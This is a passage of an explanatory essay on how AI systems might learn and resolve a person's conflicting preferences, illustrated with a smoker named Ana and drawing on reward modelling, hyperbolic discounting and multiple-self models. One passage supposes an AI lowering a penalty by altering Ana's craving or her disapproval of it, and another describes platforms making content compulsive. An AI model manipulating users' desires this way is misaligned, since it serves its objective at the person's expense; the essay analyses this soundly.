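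If the hidden influences add the same kind of independent random noise to every option, the learned ordering still matches the average utility. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that a single score also keeps any preference that holds in every context. If Ana prefers brown bread to white wherever she is, pooling data from different contexts preserves that preference. But her friends change how she rates cigarettes but not bread, so neither result covers her smoking.

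To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each option a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. They tested the models on comparisons of chatbot responses. People had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the models weren't told which was which. The researchers used r² to estimate how much of the variation in utility the visible text explains. For one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value on the combined data showed that something outside the text was affecting the judgements.

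The spread can also guide decisions. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data gave the harmful response the higher score for 25.1 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When the researchers used one of the new models and ranked each response by a score near the bottom of its spread, that figure was 13.4 percent. The new model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, against 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. Applied to Ana, this cautious rule would avoid anything she strongly rejects in any of her frames of mind. That may be sensible, but it is a normative assumption about how to treat her conflict.

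### What later work has added

Researchers have since found other ways a single score can go wrong. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three strategies whose Borda scores are 4, 3 and 2. The strategy that scores 3 yields the most utility overall, but it never comes first on any query, so the rule chooses another. A compromise that suits Ana fairly well everywhere could lose in the same way.

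Choices between two options also can't always show that a person has more than one frame of mind. If Ana favours quitting 60 percent of the time, she may do so steadily or alternate between 90 and 30 percent, and the pooled record looks the same either way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that pairwise choices can't identify the hidden types in a group of people, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three options.

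*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether any set of scores can fit a person's choices exactly. The log-odds must add up to zero around every closed loop of options. Suppose Ana prefers quitting to cutting down, and cutting down to carrying on, each with log-odds of 1. For one set of scores to fit, she must prefer quitting to carrying on with log-odds of 2, or 88 percent of the time. If she does so only 60 percent of the time, no scores fit all three comparisons. The training procedure will still return its best approximation, which can reverse the ranking she would give if she paid full attention.

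Passing the test doesn't prove much either. The same paper points out that a habit of choosing whatever is familiar can fit a single score perfectly without reflecting what the person would choose after deliberating. Ana might consistently buy her usual brand out of such a habit.

These results describe an ideal learner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models see only a small sample of comparisons and must generalise across prompts, which obscures the rule they follow. We therefore shouldn't expect an exact Borda ranking from a commercial chatbot. But a shortage of data doesn't supply the missing setting, and better training of the same kind would bring these models closer to the ideal learner, which lacks it too.

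The obvious fix is to model the context. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, combines several sets of weights and uses observed facts about the case to determine how much each set counts. It cites similar designs that infer a hidden context from the answers. For Ana, such a model could keep one set of weights for the surgery and another for evenings out. A defender of the single function can correctly say that, mathematically, the whole model is one function with the context as an input.

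Current language models are poor at using a preference only where it fits. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of situations, one that called for using a stored user preference and one that did not. When the models wrote their own answers, they handled both situations correctly in only 3.6 to 18.3 percent of pairs, usually because they applied the preference in both. In one example, a user who drank only hand-poured, single-origin coffee asked what to order at a market counter. The model advised skipping the urn and putting off coffee until the user could visit another shop, when it should have recommended something the counter had.

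### One utility function and a modelled bias

A more refined version of the view keeps one utility function but does not treat every departure from it as random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, motivate this approach with the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking, much like Ana. A model may predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong. Evans and colleagues therefore model the planner, the rule that turns preferences into actions, and build specific errors into it.

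Their planner starts with a softmax rule, under which better options are more likely but not certain:

P(action a) ∝ e^(α × EU(a))

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and α sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. If one of two actions is better by 1 point and α is 2, the person picks it about 88 percent of the time. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so at this stage the model still treats all errors as noise.

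The next step adds a systematic error. The planner multiplies the utility of anything that is d steps in the future by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. This is hyperbolic discounting, and it can make people reverse their preferences as time passes. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

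With k = 1 and d in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. From 30 days away, the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so the person plans to wait. The two are equal when the $100 is nine days away. Once it is closer than that, the person prefers the $100, and on day 30 takes it.

Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same fraction for each day of delay, can't produce this reversal. Delaying both payments by 30 days reduces their values by the same proportion, so the person still prefers the same one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a proof that exponential discounting is the only form that never reverses a preference merely because time has passed.

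### Naive and sophisticated planners

A person who discounts hyperbolically may or may not foresee the reversal in their preferences. A naive agent, as Evans and colleagues use the term, assumes that its future self will weigh the options as it does now, measuring delays from today. A sophisticated agent knows that its future self will measure delays from that later moment, so it predicts its own choices correctly.

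They illustrate this with a grid of streets and restaurants. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would go in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Ana's smoking fits the same pattern. Suppose a cigarette gives her 4 points of pleasure immediately and takes away 6 points the next day, with k = 1. Three days before a party, smoking there is worth 4/4 − 6/5 = −0.2, so she plans not to. At the party it is worth 4 − 6/2 = +1, so she smokes. If she is naive, she accepts the invitation and expects to resist. If she is sophisticated, she may suggest meeting somewhere else, or pay in advance for a course. When she can't avoid the temptation, she smokes even though she saw it coming.

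The AI has to work backwards from actions to preferences. It considers many possible people, each with their own utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The first term on the right is how probable the actions would be for that kind of person, and the second is how probable that kind of person was before the AI saw the actions. Evans and colleagues gave every possibility within set limits the same starting weight and calculated the result over a grid of values. The AI infers everything jointly, so evidence about one thing changes its view of another. From Alice's route, it concludes that either she acts very randomly or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe enough more than the donuts to head for it, but not so much more that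 she could walk past the donut shop.

Suppose the AI starts out thinking it equally likely that Ana prefers smoking or that she prefers not to smoke but discounts the future steeply. Her 24 days of smoking may be about equally probable under both explanations and so favour neither. Now suppose that 2 percent of people of the first kind would pay for a course to quit, and 30 percent of the second. Her single payment then raises the probability of the second explanation from 50 to about 94 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how one informative action can outweigh a long record, which could never happen in a model that counts choices.

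### The donut shop and the human judges

Evans and colleagues gave their model three episodes in which the same person went to the donut shop twice and to the vegetarian cafe once. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Their own model put the probability that the person preferred the cafe at 0.59 (±0.05). The person had taken the same long detour to the cafe as Beth, which makes sense for someone trying to avoid temptation. The probability was higher when the model assumed that people act less randomly.

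They then compared the model with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's, after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. The participants rated several explanations of the route, and gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier episodes and did not know whether the walker had accurate information. Thirty-one judges explained a version of Alice's route in their own words, and 40 explained a version of Beth's in which a noodle shop was closed. Many suggested false beliefs, such as the walker heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was shut. The model and the judges gave the same three leading explanations in each case, and both ranked temptation below false beliefs and simple preferences. So temptation was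 the favourite explanation only when judges already had reason to think the walker preferred the cafe.

The third experiment showed 50 people the three episodes with two visits to the donut shop. Fifty-four percent, with a margin of 7 points, inferred a preference for the cafe. This is close to the model's 59 percent but also compatible with an even split. They clearly didn't just count visits, but it is harder to claim that they recognized the donut shop visits as giving in to temptation.

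More importantly, the experiments tested whether the model's inferences about people match those that other people make. Alice was fictional, so she could not confirm or deny them. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs alternatives to human judgement as a standard. The method is still in use. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses joint inference to estimate both what language models prefer and how they depart from good planning when they play games.

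### Which choice is the mistake

Anyone who holds the refined view has to decide what counts as a bias. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utilities as what the person wants and the discounting as a bias. Someone else might say that Ana really cares more about tonight than about next year. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another, so watching Ana may not show which interpretation is right.

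Even if a person discounts hyperbolically, it isn't obvious which plan is best for them. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone considering joining a gym. Joining is worth −1 point, exercising −16, and the benefit afterwards 30. With k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 at the outset, which is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home.

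To help, an AI has to side with either the person who joined or the person now standing in the gym. Adding up the undiscounted points gives +13 for joining and exercising, which favours the person who joined. Most people would probably agree, and Ana's payment for the course suggests that she would agree in her own case. But the designer chose to add up the points without discounting, and neither the discount formula nor the softmax rule requires that choice.

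Discounting also explains why Ana's plan to quit collapses when someone offers her a cigarette. It explains her two conversations less well, because when she tells her friends that smoking is worth it, she is making a general judgement and not just reaching for a cigarette. Having cigarettes nearby might influence that judgement, but if she repeats it the next morning with none in sight, temptation is no longer a good explanation.

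### Conflict as doubt about one's own values

Ana may also have one utility function and not know what it is. Wentworth and Lorell develop this idea in the LessWrong post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They start from things people say, such as that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that a goal they chased for years was really a social script. People who say such things seem to have beliefs about their own values and to revise those beliefs when they learn more.

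Wentworth and Lorell say that evidence about a person's values comes from reward, meaning the brain's pleasant and unpleasant signals, which they distinguish from the values themselves. In their example, a person tries escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, and enjoys the taste, which is evidence that escamoles are good. The person then learns what they are eating and feels disgust, which is evidence against. After that, the person hears that the dish is healthy and raises their estimate of it again without any new feeling, because they already believe that health matters to them.

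On reflection, the person decides that the disgust is weak evidence about their values. They know they have an automatic aversion to insects in the mouth, which explains the feeling whether or not they value the dish. Statisticians call this "explaining away", because learning that one cause was present makes another less likely.

The same reasoning applies to Ana's cravings. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that she truly values smoking and, independently, a 50 percent chance that she is dependent on nicotine, and that either would be enough to cause a craving. When she feels one, the probability that she values smoking rises to 67 percent. If she then learns that she is dependent, it falls back to 50 percent, because the craving is now no evidence either way about whether she values smoking.

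On this account, Ana gives different answers because different evidence comes to mind in each place. A good AI would help her find out more, perhaps by suggesting a smoke-free month with the same friends to see whether she enjoys the cigarettes or only the company. If this is right, her answers should move closer together as she gains experience. If she has quit and restarted several times and still gives two confident, opposite answers, doubt becomes a less likely explanation.

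The follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, argues that a person's values are real, and so there is a fact for Ana to discover, to the extent that a single consistent valuation compactly describes the person's reward signals. It accepts that there may be no such valuation. It also allows values to change, as they may with age or parenthood, when one valuation describes the earlier signals and another the later ones. Ana's signals would have to fit one valuation that takes company into account. Otherwise her values would change every time she went from the surgery to the bar.

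The post treats a drug rush as a faulty signal, like a television that suddenly turns half blue. One commenter objects that some people say they value the drug and think it's awesome. The commenter argues that a thing can seem good while "myself pursuing it" seems bad, and that people call the rush an intrusion only when they judge the pursuit bad. The reply in the comments is that a person's model of the world includes themselves, so they can value a thing and their pursuit of it differently. This is reasonable, but it keeps the single valuation by adding a preference about one's own pursuits.

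### Preferences about preferences

Hyperbolic discounting contains no such preference. A sophisticated Ana avoids the party because she expects to smoke there and, ahead of time, prefers not to. Her preference is about what she will do, and she objects to the desire for a cigarette only because it will make her smoke.

Suppose Ana is about to spend a month at a research station with no tobacco, where her craving for cigarettes can't affect what she does and isn't even unpleasant. A sophisticated planner in her position would pay nothing for a pill that removed the craving. A person who wants not to want cigarettes might still pay for it, because they object to the desire itself. At home, the two would behave the same way, avoiding the same parties and paying for the same course.

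A single function can cover this case with the penalty for craving described above, but the penalty is one more term in the sum. If having the craving subtracts 3 points and the cigarette adds 4, a cigarette that leaves the craving in place still comes out ahead. Ana's disapproval of her desire counts against the cigarette as a higher price would. Some people think this is right, and others think her disapproval should have a different kind of influence.

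A designer might instead subtract points whenever Ana has a craving she disapproves of. Soares's warning then applies, because the AI could remove the penalty by changing either the craving or her disapproval. The function scores these changes equally unless the designer specifies which of the two she wants to keep. With that addition, it is still one utility function, but it now contains a model of her first-order desire, her judgement of that desire, and which of them she would want to keep.

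## The view that a person contains several competing systems

A utility function gives Ana one ranking, however many terms it contains. Some economists and psychologists instead model a person as two or more decision-makers with different aims. Paying for the course and smoking her next cigarette can then both be sensible choices, made by different parts of Ana. The designer no longer has to treat either as an error, but has to say how the parts interact and which of them the AI should serve.

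### A planner and a series of doers

According to Shefrin (2025), the first formal economic model of this kind appeared in a 1981 article by Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin. In its background paper for the 2017 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) described the model as one of Thaler's contributions. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) contains an earlier version.

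In this model, a person who lives for T periods consists of T doers and one planner. The doer in period t controls that period's consumption, cₜ, and cares only about the immediate satisfaction it brings, Zₜ(cₜ). The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers and would like to

maximise V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T) subject to c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ Y

where Y is the person's total income. The planner can't simply carry out the best plan, because the doers do the spending. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything at once.

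The planner can respond with rules that limit a doer's options, such as a pension plan that locks money away. It can also change what the doer enjoys, through a parameter θ that Shefrin and Thaler compare to guilt. A guilty doer wants less, but also gets less satisfaction from what it consumes.

Suppose Ana has $100 to spend over two weekends. Each weekend's doer gets satisfaction √c from spending c dollars, and the planner adds the two together. Spending $50 each weekend gives the highest total, about 14.1, but the first doer would spend the whole $100, for a total of 10. An account that releases $50 a week restores the best plan. If the planner uses guilt instead, the first doer's satisfaction becomes √c − θc, where θ is the strength of the guilt. The planner does best by setting θ at about 0.11, which leads the first doer to spend $20 and leave $80 for the second. The total is then about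 11.2, which is better than with no control but worse than with the account, because guilt makes the first weekend less enjoyable. A smoker who relied on guilt would similarly smoke less and enjoy each cigarette less.

Shefrin and Thaler used the model to explain Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. A planner may value the way these clubs restrict choice. In standard theory, nobody gains by restricting their own choices, so ordinary savings accounts should have driven the clubs out. But strict rules often need outside enforcement and can't allow for every legitimate exception.

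### The cost of restraint

Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, which they revised in 2006, describe a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. All of them agree about how good each present outcome is, but the short-run selves ignore the future. The long-run self can change what a short-run self wants, at a cost to both. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under certain assumptions, the result is the same as if one decision-maker maximised the expected value of

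Σₜ δᵗ × [u(yₜ, aₜ) − C(yₜ, aₜ)]

Here u is the immediate benefit of action aₜ in situation yₜ, δ is the factor that multiplies an outcome's weight for each period of delay (exponential discounting), and C is the cost of self-control. In a simple version, C is γ times the difference between the immediate benefit of the most tempting option and that of the chosen option.

If we ignore discounting, a cigarette at the earlier party gives Ana 4 points of pleasure and takes away 6 the next day, so smoking is worth −2. Not smoking is worth −4γ, because resisting causes a strain of 4γ. She resists if γ is 0.25, because the strain is only 1 point, but smokes if γ is 0.75, because the strain is 3 points. Her long-run self views cigarettes the same way in both cases, but in the second, the strain of refusing one is greater than the net loss from smoking. Avoiding the party would take much less self-control,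 because the short-run self that makes that decision has little at stake.

People find temptation harder to resist when their minds are busy. Fudenberg and Levine take this as evidence that the cost of self-control rises faster than in proportion to the temptation. If so, adding an option that a person rejects can change her choice among the others. Suppose Ana's cost of self-control is 0.2 times the square of the gap in pleasure between the most tempting option and the one she chooses. Nicotine gum gives her no pleasure and does no harm, one cigarette gives 2 points of pleasure and does 3 points of harm later, and smoking all evening gives 4 and does 10. If only the gum and one cigarette are available, the gum scores −0.8 and the cigarette −1, so she takes the gum. If a full pack is available, the gum scores −3.2, one cigarette −1.8 and smoking all evening −6, so she has one cigarette.

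The pack changes what Ana chooses even though she doesn't finish it, whereas adding gum to the list in the earlier shopping example changed only the reward model's ranking. An AI that orders her shopping would therefore have to consider how each purchase affects her other choices.

### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains self-control without a separate planner. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (2013), he starts from hyperbolic discounting and adds that people treat their present choice as a test case for how they will choose later. If Ana smokes tonight, she has less reason to believe that she will abstain tomorrow, so tonight's decision can affect a whole series of evenings.

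Suppose Ana could have the same cigarette every evening, and that she discounts hyperbolically as before (k = 1). Tonight's cigarette on its own is worth +1, so she smokes if she considers only tonight. Tomorrow's is worth 4/2 − 6/3 = 0 to her now, and the one after that is worth 4/3 − 6/4 ≈ −0.17. All later ones are also negative. If her choice tonight determines what she does for seven evenings, including tonight, smoking is worth +0.06 in total, so she smokes. If it determines eight, smoking is worth −0.10, and she abstains. With exponential discounting, every evening's value would have the same sign, so grouping the evenings would not change her choice.

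Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party gains by cheating once but loses if cheating ends the cooperation. Tonight's Ana would like to smoke and have all the later Anas abstain. She can have both only if she finds an excuse the later ones won't copy, such as a friend's birthday, and using such excuses too often would end the cooperation.

Experiments give the idea some support. The review *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a study in which people chose between a smaller, sooner food reward and a larger, later one. They were more patient when one choice fixed the outcome for five weeks than when they could choose again each week. In another study, smokers became more patient after researchers suggested that people often repeat their earlier choices. Ainslie notes that such suggestions work less well than a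 binding choice, and that the inner bargaining is very hard to test because it feeds back on itself.

The theory also explains why one lapse can lead to a collapse. Ainslie cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers craved more drink when they believed they had been drinking, whether or not their punch contained alcohol. After breaking enough promises to themselves, a person may no longer be able to believe any resolution they make. Ainslie calls this a kind of bankruptcy and suggests that the advice to stay sober one day at a time helps because it requires very little trust.

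Sotala's later writing on LessWrong gives the parts more independence, describing the mind as a collection of subagents that have their own goals and beliefs and compete to control behaviour. Sotala draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy in which people try to understand what a troublesome part of themselves is protecting them from. A subagent that makes Ana smoke might be trying to keep her from feeling lonely. She could then resolve the conflict by finding company elsewhere, without either subagent having to defeat the other. This is a richer account of resolution than a planner imposing a rule, but it requires the modeller to invent many more parts.

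### When longer use means lower welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies a two-system model to online platforms. It compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may hope that someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item triggers the impulsive system 1, and the user automatically goes on to the next. Otherwise system 2, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. The user also gives up W per item, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

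A session therefore has two phases. System 2 is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then system 1 may keep the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs system 2 W. If the user visits at all, the expected length of the session and its expected value to system 2 are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected welfare is negative.

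Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its content more and more compulsive:

| Chance that an item hooks system 1 (p) | Expected items per session | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The user's consumption rises from five items to seven while their welfare falls by four-fifths, and then the user quits. Until then, anyone judging the platform by session length alone would think it was doing well. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting that maximises use leaves the user with no net benefit.

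Welfare can also rise when sessions get longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 5/6, the session again lasts six items, but welfare rises to 3. The platform can't distinguish this change from the one that lowered welfare to 1.5 by session length alone, so it needs other evidence about the content or the user. Compulsive content isn't always bad either, since the same change may make an item both harder to leave and more valuable to system 2.

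These results depend on treating system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, a choice Kleinberg and colleagues state openly. Suppose instead that system 1's enjoyment counts equally, and that system 1 gets 1 point from each item that hooks it and nothing from the others. At p = 1/2, system 1 gets 3 points per session on average. The combined total is then 4.5, compared with 2.5 at p = 0, so the more compulsive platform looks better. The equations describe the conflict, but the designer still has to decide whose points to count.

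### Majority rule inside one person

If a person has several parts, or judges options by several criteria, we can think of resolving conflicts among them as a collective decision. Majority rule is an obvious way to decide, but it can fail to give an answer.

Suppose Ana could quit smoking, smoke only with friends, or carry on as she is. She cares about health, enjoyment and ease. She thinks smoking only with friends is the most enjoyable option. Carrying on is the easiest, followed by quitting, because smoking only with friends means deciding again on every evening out.

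| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | quit | only with friends | carry on |
| Enjoyment | only with friends | carry on | quit |
| Ease | carry on | quit | only with friends |

Ana ranks quitting above smoking only with friends for health and ease. She ranks smoking only with friends above carrying on as before for health and enjoyment, and carrying on above quitting for enjoyment and ease. Each option loses to another on two of the three criteria, so her preferences form a cycle even though each criterion ranks the options consistently.

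The mathematician Kenneth May tested whether people choose like this. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe his experiment, in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and C was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Seventeen students gave circular answers, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as majority rule would predict. If the direction of each circle had been random, the chance of all 17 agreeing would have been about 1 in 65,000.

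May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that utility theory can't describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an informal experiment in which 45 of the 62 students were consistent, and 21 of those simply ranked the candidates by intelligence. In a more recent experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners and rarely made circular choices. Majority rule may describe how some people handle an unfamiliar choice, but most people seem to settle such conflicts in another way.

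### When the impossibility theorem applies

Majority rule isn't the only rule with this kind of trouble. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining several rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every ranking puts one option above another, so does the result.
- The order of two options in the result depends only on how the rankings order those two.
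- No single ranking always decides the result.

Arrow wrote about groups, but his proof applies equally to one person's criteria or selves. It applies to Ana if the AI has only each criterion's ranking of her options and its rule for combining them must meet all four conditions.

A person has more ways to avoid this problem than a group does. The last condition rules out a dictator, which matters for fairness between people, but Ana wrongs nobody if she lets health decide everything. The students who ranked partners by intelligence also largely let one criterion decide. That would be unfair only if we think of a person's selves as having claims of their own.

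The first condition may also be too demanding. Suppose Ana found it easiest to carry on smoking as before, harder to smoke only with friends, and hardest to quit. Her options would then lie on a line from most smoking to least. By each criterion, one option would be best, and the others would be worse the further they were from it in either direction. Majority rule always gives a consistent ranking in such cases when the number of criteria is odd. Here, smoking only with friends would beat both alternatives.

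The most useful way to break the cycle is to compare strengths of preference. If Ana can say that the gain to her health from quitting matters more to her than the lost enjoyment, the AI has information that rankings leave out. The strengths must be on a common scale. If she can't compare health with enjoyment, it is no use knowing that quitting helps her health twice as much as cutting down. Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that people can make such trade-offs, and are more inclined to do so when they realise that their preferences form a cycle. But the trade-offs aren't always easy, and people who can't make them may be tempted to use a rule such as "choose whichever option is better on 11 of 12 criteria", which can still produce a cycle when there are twelve options.

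The comparison may be harder between selves at different times. The economist Robert Strotz, whom Shefrin and Thaler quote, described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and saw that comparing their utility would raise the same problem as comparing the utility of different people. An AI can ask Ana how much health matters to her compared with pleasure, but her answer comes from only one of the selves it is trying to compare.

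### Votes, sums and bargains

Suppose Ana can give her options points on a common scale:

| Criterion | Quit | Only with friends | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Enjoyment | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ease | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 9 |

These points give the same rankings as before, so majority rule still produces a cycle. Smoking only with friends has the highest total because it is a good compromise on health and the best option for enjoyment. If health counts double, however, quitting wins by 22 points to 20. A weighted sum always gives an answer, but the designer has to defend the weights. It is also a single utility function, so anyone who accepts this rule has returned to the previous view.

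Bargaining starts from what happens if the parties don't agree, which here is presumably that Ana carries on smoking. Among the options that leave no party worse off than this fallback, John Nash's bargaining solution picks the one with the largest product of the parties' gains over it. Quitting is worse than carrying on for both enjoyment and ease, and smoking only with friends is worse for ease. So there is no deal, and Ana carries on smoking, although that option has the lowest total.

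This could change with a new option, in which the AI orders a single cigarette for each evening out. Ana might then no longer have to decide anything, and ease could rise from 0 to 6. The gains over carrying on would be 7 for health, 2 for enjoyment and 1 for ease, so the deal would be better on every criterion. Nash's rule doesn't need a common scale, since doubling all the health points doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. But the result depends heavily on the fallback, and a person with an addiction may have a fallback that they would not choose. In Ainslie's bargaining, unlike Nash's, no formula divides the gains, and an agreement lasts only while each successive self has reason to keep it.

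An AI can use bargaining to search for better options without accepting the fallback as fair. When no option satisfies everything a person values, the AI still has to choose or leave the choice to the person. *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict* (Morgan and Wyner, 2026) defines moral conflict as this situation, in which no single action respects all of an agent's values.

### How many selves are too many

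A theory that divides a person into enough selves can explain any set of choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) made this precise in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. They assume we know what a person would choose from every possible menu drawn from N options. Several rankings can together explain these choices if each choice is the best available option according to at least one ranking.

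N rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among N options, because we can put a different option at the top of each ranking and explain each choice with the ranking that has the chosen option at the top. Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 always suffice. They pick an option that the person doesn't choose from the full menu, leave out the ranking with that option at the top, and put it second in all the others. When the person chooses it from a smaller menu, at least one other option is missing, and the ranking with that missing option at the top explains the choice. They also prove that as N grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need all N − 1 rankings.

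Ana has only three options, so a model with two selves, each with its own ranking, can explain any choices she makes among them, including circular ones. The model's fit is therefore no evidence that she has two selves. If two rankings explained all her choices among 20 products, the fit would be much more impressive.

Kalai and colleagues propose measuring how meaningful the explanation is by the smallest number of rankings that suffices, and admit that this measure is crude. For example, a polite guest might always take the second-largest slice of cake. With 16 slices of different sizes, their method needs four rankings to explain this, although "take the second largest" is a simple rule. A good explanation should also specify in advance when each ranking applies. Ana's choices could disprove the claim that she follows one ranking on evenings out and another at all other times, but not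 the claim that she follows whichever ranking fits.

The models in this section also restrict what each self can want and do. Shefrin and Thaler's doers care only about the present, so a doer can't open a pension. Fudenberg and Levine's short-run selves always agree with the long-run self about present outcomes. These restrictions lead to predictions, but rival models share some of them. Paying for a course, for example, fits both a planner with an unruly doer and the sophisticated hyperbolic discounter of the previous section. It would be more telling if Ana gave in more often when tired, as expected if self-control becomes harder, or abstained more when someone pointed out that tonight's choice may set a pattern.

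### Real parts or a modelling device

The economists claim little about what the selves are. Shefrin and Thaler write that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences. Fudenberg and Levine cite brain-imaging evidence for separate short-term and long-term processes, but say their model can also describe one self with two interacting subsystems. They prove that a single optimisation gives the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell from choices alone which reading is right. Kleinberg and colleagues use the names "system 1" and "system 2" without relying on the psychology usually associated with them. Sotala is more willing to treat the parts as a description of the mind.

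Whether the competing systems are real parts of a person or only terms in a model may not matter for prediction, but it matters more when the AI decides whose welfare to promote. Nobody loses anything when the AI overrides Ana's impulsive self if that self is only a term in an equation, but if it is a part of her with its own interests, she may lose something she cares about.

Designers can't assume that the self that plans ahead is right. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner, but who at dinner time will want meat. If he shops at three, he has no obvious reason to buy fish, because knowing that his preference will change doesn't make the earlier one right. But someone who orders dinner in advance because the smell of the restaurant makes them order too much regards the later preference as a mistake. The planner has authority in this case because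 the person accepts its judgement, not merely because that judgement came first.

The models also differ in how much weight they give to immediate pleasure. Shefrin and Thaler's planner values the doers' satisfaction, so guilt and abstinence both count as losses. Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self shares the short-run selves' enjoyment and also cares about the future. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 1's enjoyment only if system 2 values it too. Two AIs could therefore both use a two-system model of Ana and disagree about how much her pleasure in smoking matters.

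Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a harder case in *Humans are not agents*. A person doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but every year wants to live until the next. Acting on the short-term preference every year would mean living forever. The person has no settled view about which preference should take priority, and will adopt the view of whichever of two philosophers they meet first. One favours long-term preferences and the other short-term ones. An AI that arranges the person's meetings has to choose which philosopher they meet first.

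Armstrong suggests modeling this person as having a mixture of both sets of preferences, depending on whom they meet. That describes the conflict accurately, but the AI can't use it to decide which meeting to arrange. Whichever it picks, the person will later approve of the result. An AI that helps people while learning what they want will often be in this position, so it can't treat their later approval as proof that it chose well.

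### What these models make of Ana

Like the planner with a built-in bias, these models give Ana's one payment for the course more weight than a simple count would. The payment looks like an attempt by a forward-looking part of her to limit what she does later. If she reorders cigarettes more often, they may have become harder to resist.

The advice differs in detail. A planner-doer model suggests that the AI should help Ana make a rule, for instance by agreeing, at her request, not to order cigarettes for a month. Fudenberg and Levine's model suggests removing temptations in advance, and accepting that on some evenings a cigarette may be better for her than the effort of refusing one. On Ainslie's account, the AI should help her choose a resolution she can believe in and avoid supplying excuses, especially "It's only this once."

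The timing of her six smoke-free days could help to distinguish these accounts. The days should tend to come in runs if lapses undermine her confidence. If her smoking depends instead on how hard it is to resist that day, they should fall on days when she was rested or had no cigarettes nearby. Thirty days is a short record, and a quiet week could also produce a run, so the AI would also need to know something about her circumstances.

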